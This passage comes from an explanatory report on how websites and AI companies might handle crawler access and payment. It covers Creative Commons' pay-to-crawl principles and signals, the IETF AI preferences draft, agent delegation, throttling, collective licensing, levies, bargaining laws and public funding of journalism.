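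The research that Peyronnet cites suggests that AI training could lose different material, mainly specialised knowledge from major publishers. An AI company can fill some of those gaps by buying a licence, but the Internet Archive has no comparable way to recover a missing record of how a page looked on a particular day.

There is much less evidence about how blocking varies by language. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that European media are among the sites blocking the Archive, but Nieman Lab's list is mostly American, so it can't show whether publishers in other languages block more or less often than English-language ones. The three datasets in *Consent in Crisis* are also mainly English.

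Smaller languages could be more vulnerable because they have fewer sources. If 20 websites supply most of the online text in a language and five of them block crawlers, archives and AI developers could lose a quarter of that text, while losing five English sites would make little difference. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to repeat the *Consent in Crisis* audit for each language and check the rules for archiving crawlers separately from those for AI crawlers.

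## Proposals for charging without closing the web

An ideal system for charging AI companies would pay the people who produce web pages and cover the cost of serving crawlers. It would also keep access free for human readers and public-interest crawlers, and it would work even when companies don't want to pay. No proposal so far does all four well.

*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes two ways the web is closing. AI companies lock up information through exclusive deals, and site owners restrict access to defend themselves. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear an outcome that suits large AI companies and publishers but shuts out everyone else.

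### Creative Commons' conditions

In December 2025, Creative Commons, which Tumadóttir runs, gave cautious support to charging crawlers. It thinks charges could keep pages public that would otherwise go behind paywalls, and could help independent sites that crawlers are knocking offline.

Creative Commons fears that the companies running pay-to-crawl systems could gain the power to "dictate how we experience the web", and that rights holders could profit without sharing the money with the people who made the work. Its *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) points out that a site charging for content is not always its creator or owner. A forum that charges crawlers, for example, is selling posts its users wrote for free.

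Creative Commons proposed seven principles, which today's systems follow unevenly:

| Principle | Where charging systems stand |
|---|---|
| Charging should not be a default | Cloudflare blocks some AI crawlers by default, but owners have to choose to charge them |
| Sites should have finer choices than one blanket rule | Cloudflare's owners can set a rule for each crawler, and RSL licences can distinguish between uses and users |
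| Sites should be able to slow crawlers down, not only block them | Pay Per Crawl offers "allow", "charge" and "block" |
| Public-interest access and legal rights should survive | This depends on each site making exceptions |
| Systems should use open, standard parts | RSL and x402 are open, but Cloudflare and TollBit each require their own account |
| Payment should be able to support groups and the wider commons | The Internet Licensing Collective sells for many publishers together |
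| Systems should not track what happens to content | Charging by use needs records of exactly that |

The fourth principle includes a rule that refusing to pay shouldn't by itself make a lawful use illegal. This would protect both a researcher who has a legal right to copy a page and an AI company whose training counts as fair use, so a publisher that wanted a royalty from that company would have to rely on blocking it.

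The principles say most about keeping access open. They don't set a price, and Creative Commons can't make Cloudflare or anyone else follow them.

### From signals to contracts

In June 2025 Creative Commons launched a draft of CC signals, machine-readable statements of what creators expect from AI developers who use their work. Creators could ask for credit, or for money or other help for themselves or the wider "ecosystem". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they could also limit use to open-source AI models.

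The contribution option that Creative Commons added to RSL in December 2025 is based on the same idea. A site that chooses it asks AI developers for a "good faith monetary or in-kind contribution" without naming a price. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* distinguishes this from a toll because it considers paying a fee a transaction and giving back a responsibility. An AI company that used a volunteer-run website about birds might decide to donate $5,000 or only $50, pay the hosting bill, or lend the site an engineer. Creative Commons acknowledges that it still has to work out what would meet this condition.

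Many people told Creative Commons that signals nobody could enforce wouldn't change how AI companies behave. Creative Commons accepted this criticism in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026). It had considered rewriting its licences, but the licences work through copyright, and in some countries the law lets AI companies train on a work whatever its licence requires.

Creative Commons is turning CC signals into a contract. *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) describes a standard agreement that an organisation could use when it offers its collection in bulk, through an API or as a download. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment and the Munch Museum were among the organisations that helped refine it in November 2026. Creative Commons plans to release a public test version in early 2027, more than a year later than it first announced. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure*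 (2026) sets out a plan under which heavy users could face more conditions, while public-interest users would face none.

A contract is much stronger than a signal because a court can enforce it even where copyright law allows the use. But it binds only those who agree to it, and an AI company that scrapes a museum's public pages instead of signing up for the download has not agreed. The museum would still need rate limits or other defences to make the official download more attractive than scraping. A large, well-organised collection has something to offer companies that sign up, as Wikimedia Enterprise does, but a local news site with 3,000 articles has much less because a crawler can collect them all in an afternoon.

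### Whether Creative Commons has abandoned free sharing

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, thinks Creative Commons has changed sides. Downes (2025) lists the harms Creative Commons itself expects from charging and concludes that they make such systems "unambiguously bad". He thinks the seven principles have no chance of protecting the open web. Creative Commons acknowledges that some in the open movement see any attempt to control AI uses beyond copyright as a betrayal, while others think it is essential.

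Creative Commons says that free access for everyone may no longer be available. In *Why CC Signals* (2025), it says it wants "a path between a free-for-all and an internet of paywalls". According to Roettgers's *Keeping the web alive, despite AI*, Creative Commons' communications director, Rebecca Ross, told a meeting that people might eventually stop sharing their work at all. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), Tumadóttir argues that creators who can't set any conditions on AI use may restrict access for everybody instead.

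Whether charging crawlers makes the web less open depends largely on what sites would do if they couldn't charge. Charging makes a site less open if it would otherwise have stayed free for everyone, but it could keep a site open to people if the site would otherwise have required a login. Some sites have already added logins partly because of scraping, so the fear behind Creative Commons' position is reasonable. But those cases don't show that income from crawlers would have kept the pages open.

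Molly White, who writes about technology and edits Wikipedia, also argues in *Wait, not like that* that AI companies threaten open knowledge mainly by killing the projects that produce it, rather than by using their material.

Creative Commons still encourages free sharing with people. *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) advises creators to use the most permissive licence that meets their goals, because stricter licences hinder human users and do little to stop AI companies. Creative Commons has moved away from treating all uses alike, as Downes says, but "abandoned" is too strong a word.

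### Who counts as a public-interest crawler

Any exemption for public-interest crawlers needs someone to decide which crawlers qualify. A signed request can identify a university but not its purpose.

Each site could decide for itself who counts as a researcher, but a student who wanted to study 1,000 newspapers would then need 1,000 approvals. At ten minutes a request, asking for them would take about four working weeks. Cloudflare could save her much of that time by approving her once for all its customers, but then a company that sells charging systems would be deciding who is a researcher, and Creative Commons worries about that kind of power. Universities and libraries could run a shared register instead. They would be more independent, though a freelance journalist or an amateur archivist might have no institution to vouch for them.

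Even an honest exempt crawler can end up supplying data to AI companies. Hollich cites a German case, *Kneschke v. LAION*, which established that non-profit research bodies may lawfully scrape works to build AI training datasets. LAION, a non-profit, publishes such datasets for anyone to use, and Stability AI trained its commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, on them. Common Crawl's data has reached AI companies in a similar way.

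As a partial safeguard, EU law denies the research exception to an organisation if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. This would stop an AI company from setting up a private research institute to do its scraping, but not from using a dataset that everyone can download, because nobody has preferential access to it.

Protecting public-interest access to the web conflicts with preventing its misuse. A site could, for example, admit an exempt crawler on condition that it didn't pass pages on to commercial AI developers. A student could easily agree to that, but Common Crawl would have to stop making its data available for anyone to download. The site would also have to trace copies to check compliance, and that kind of monitoring goes against Creative Commons' seventh principle.

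Requiring archives to wait a year before offering news in bulk might help. They could still collect it immediately, but AI companies would need a licence for fresh articles. This wouldn't protect a site whose value lies in old material, such as a collection of recipes.

### A common vocabulary for AI preferences

Sites could state their exceptions and refusals more clearly if every crawler understood the same terms. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, set out its draft of 19 August, which has only two categories. A site that wanted to appear in search results but keep its pages out of AI training would write:

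```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The draft defines training as changing a model that generates synthetic content. The site's refusal therefore wouldn't apply to a biologist who used photographs to teach a program to recognise birds. It would apply to a university that trained a chatbot for research, just as it would to OpenAI, because the vocabulary classifies uses regardless of who the user is. Creative Commons has proposed additions to protect public-interest uses, but the August draft contains no category for them.

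A more serious gap for publishers is that neither the search category nor the training category covers an answer engine that fetches an article and summarises it without training a model on it. The search category requires a link to the original page and excludes summaries, while the training category covers changes to a model. The publisher in the example has refused training and allowed search, but its preference about AI summaries remains "unknown".

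Progress has been slow. According to the IETF's notes from March 2026, an earlier draft had failed to win consensus, and minutes from a meeting that month show that the group had removed many of the contentious terms. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but the draft published that month includes a warning that its contents don't reflect a consensus of the group.

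A finished standard wouldn't collect any money or stop a crawler. Keller and Thomson write that a company receiving a preference can choose whether to follow it. The standard could still matter where refusals have legal force, as in the EU, because an AI company would find it harder to claim that it hadn't understood a refusal.

### Charging an agent what its user would owe

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose that an AI agent should owe a site whatever the person it represents would owe. They would set new charges only for uses that have no human equivalent:

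| What the agent or crawler is doing | What it would owe |
|---|---|
| Reading a free page for one person | Nothing, within a daily limit |
| Reading a locked page for a subscriber | Nothing beyond the existing subscription |
| Building a search index | Credit, and visitors sent to the site |
| Collecting text to train a commercial model | A negotiated licence fee |
| Serving content to millions of people | A payment into a collective pool |

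Suppose a reader pays a newspaper $10 a month and asks her agent to summarise 30 of its articles. At one cent per fetch, the newspaper would charge another 30 cents for articles her subscription already covers. Under the proposal, she pays nothing extra because she logs in once and gives the agent a delegation token, a digital pass that proves she subscribes. The token can expire, and its terms can forbid training and redistribution.

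The principle works much less well for pages funded by advertising. A person who reads a free article owes nothing, so neither does her agent. But her visit might have earned the site a cent from advertisements, while the agent's visit earns nothing. If 300,000 of a site's monthly visits moved from people to their agents, the site would lose $3,000 a month and have no right to charge for those visits.

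Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents could include a publisher's advertisements in their answers. They concede that AI companies have little incentive to do this, especially if those companies sell their own advertisements. They compare a possible requirement to show publishers' advertisements to the "must-carry" rules that oblige some television services to carry certain channels, but leave the details for later work.

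The proposal also relies on agents telling the truth about their purpose. In one example, a site gives each personal agent 100,000 tokens (small pieces of text, totaling roughly 75,000 words) a day for free. An AI company that wanted 100 million tokens for training could pretend to be 1,000 personal agents and collect them in a day. Bandara and colleagues would require signed requests, but they acknowledge that a company with a valid key can still lie about why it wants a page.

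Even honest agents may fit more than one row of the table. TollBit's 2025 experiment found that ChatGPT kept a page it had fetched for one user and used it to answer others. The original fetch was personal, but reusing the page looked more like a service for many people.

### Free at low speed, paid at high speed

A site can let everyone fetch pages slowly for free and charge only those who want them quickly. If a newspaper allowed two requests a second, a student who checks 5,000 articles every hour would stay within the limit, because she needs about 1.4 a second. A company that wanted 10 million pages would have to wait 58 days or pay for faster access.

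Wikimedia already limits free bots and sells faster delivery through Wikimedia Enterprise. Creative Commons supports throttling, and its planned contract would help other institutions do something similar.

Slow free access protects servers well, and it solves much of the exemption problem because nobody has to prove that their purpose is worthy. The limit must be set carefully, since an archive saving every version of a busy news site may need more than two pages a second. Scrapers can also get around the limit by using many addresses.

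Charging for faster access earns publishers very little for their writing. An answer engine can fetch one article slowly for free and use it in 2,000 answers. A company collecting old pages for training may not mind waiting 58 days. Speed is worth most for prices, sports results and breaking news, but even then buyers are paying more for delivery than for reporting.

### Licensing as a group

Publishers that license their work together can charge a share of an AI company's revenue instead of a price per page. The Internet Licensing Collective has begun doing this with Yahoo.

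A collective of websites could make public-interest access easier. If all its members agreed to the same free terms for research, a student who wanted to use 1,000 of their sites would need one approval instead of 1,000. The collective could also pay for audits and lawsuits that small sites can't afford. But it has bargaining power only if its members can withhold their pages, which gives them a reason to improve their defences against scrapers. Archives would then depend on the collective to exempt them.

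A fee set as a share of revenue doesn't rise with the number of fetches, so a licensed company has no financial reason to crawl less. Members with expensive servers would need a limit on crawling speed or a separate bandwidth charge.

Collectives also tend to leave out people who never join. EU law lets member states allow a representative collective to license non-members' work too, if those non-members can opt out. This could include people who run hobby websites about subjects such as steam engines, although the collective would still have to find them before it could pay them.

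### A levy paid into a fund

Under a levy, AI companies would pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund that supports people and institutions that produce information. Payment would not depend on the ability to keep crawlers out, so a site could receive money without blocking anyone.

Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future, who also co-wrote the IETF draft, has developed the idea in the most detail. His *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025) proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would go to creators and rights holders, as well as public broadcasters, museums, libraries, open projects and publicly funded AI.

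Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* argues for charging AI companies when they sell a service rather than when they train a model. During training, nobody knows what the model will earn or how much any page will contribute to it. When the company sells a service, its revenue is known. Charging at that point also leaves researchers and open-source developers free to collect text and build models. It avoids much of the problem of companies getting text through exempt groups, because a company that used such a group's dataset would still pay when it sold the finished product.

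Other proposals differ mainly in who gets the money:

- A working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, published in December 2025, would require payments linked to AI revenue. Collecting societies would pass them to registered rights holders. Keller objects that this leaves out volunteers, archives and everyone else who isn't in the copyright system.
- Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, wants a European levy that would pay for new work and support the cultural sector. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, it would apply to foreign companies too, and would protect AI developers from liability for training on material that is accessible online.
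- *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British academic proposal, would make a compulsory licence and a levy conditions of operating in the UK's AI market.

None of these appears to have become law by December 2026.

A levy on AI revenue would be easier to enforce than a price per page, because a government can collect it from any company with customers in the country, even if the company disguises its crawlers. That revenue can still be hard to define if a company sells AI as part of a larger software package.

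Dividing the money would be harder. A 1% levy on $2 billion of sales would raise $20 million. Split equally among 2,000 newsrooms, that is $10,000 each, which would not cover the $36,000 a year lost by the site in the earlier break-even example. Sharing it by readership would favour large publishers, and sharing it by the number of articles would reward publishing machine-written ones. Somebody would have to choose how to divide it, and governments might be tempted to favour friendly publishers.

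Customers might pay much of the levy. Peukert's study for the European Parliament (2025) finds that end users, rather than AI firms, largely bear the cost of copyright royalties. A levy also wouldn't pay a site's server bill unless the fund set money aside for it. Keller thinks publishers should still be able to set terms when an answer engine fetches their pages in real time, so his levy would replace charges for training but still allow many other charges.

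### Laws that make companies bargain

Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, the government can designate a platform, which must then negotiate payment with news publishers. If they can't agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer, which gives both sides a reason to make a reasonable one. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers to avoid designation, but in March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it wouldn't renew its deals.

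Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which publishers share largely according to how many journalists they employ. That method funds new reporting more directly than archive fees do. Meta avoided the law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

Both laws were written in response to search engines and social networks, and they don't fit answer engines well. An AI company could copy Meta and stop using news from a country that made it pay. It would lose more than Meta did, because its answers about current events would get worse, but foreign news sites might make up for part of that loss. Britain's order on Google's AI features lets publishers refuse to have their content used, but it doesn't guarantee them payment.

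Bargaining laws don't require a site to block anyone, so readers and archives keep their access. They are also fairly easy to enforce against a few large, well-known companies. But they usually cover only news publishers above a certain size, which leaves out Wikipedia, SourceHut and most museums. The payments also aren't based on server costs.

### Public funding

Governments can also pay for pages directly, on the condition that access is free. Canada's Local Journalism Initiative pays for reporters in places with little local news. Other news organisations can republish their stories under a Creative Commons licence. In 2024 the government committed C$58.8 million to fund the programme for three years, until March 2027.

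Public funding for stories that many sites can republish pays reporters and keeps their work open, and it doesn't depend on catching crawlers. These stories are also harder to lose when one paper closes or blocks an archive. But taxpayers cover the cost while AI companies use the stories for free, and the sites that host them still have to handle the crawlers.

Public money can also support paywalls. From 2020 to 2024, Canada gave readers a tax credit for digital news subscriptions, which made paywalled news cheaper for subscribers but gave nothing to readers of free sites.

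Reporters who depend on a government grant may find it harder to criticise that government, and a new government can end the programme. Public broadcasters have long faced both problems. Keller wants public funding for AI systems as well, because he doesn't think a levy alone could pay for an alternative to the commercial ones.
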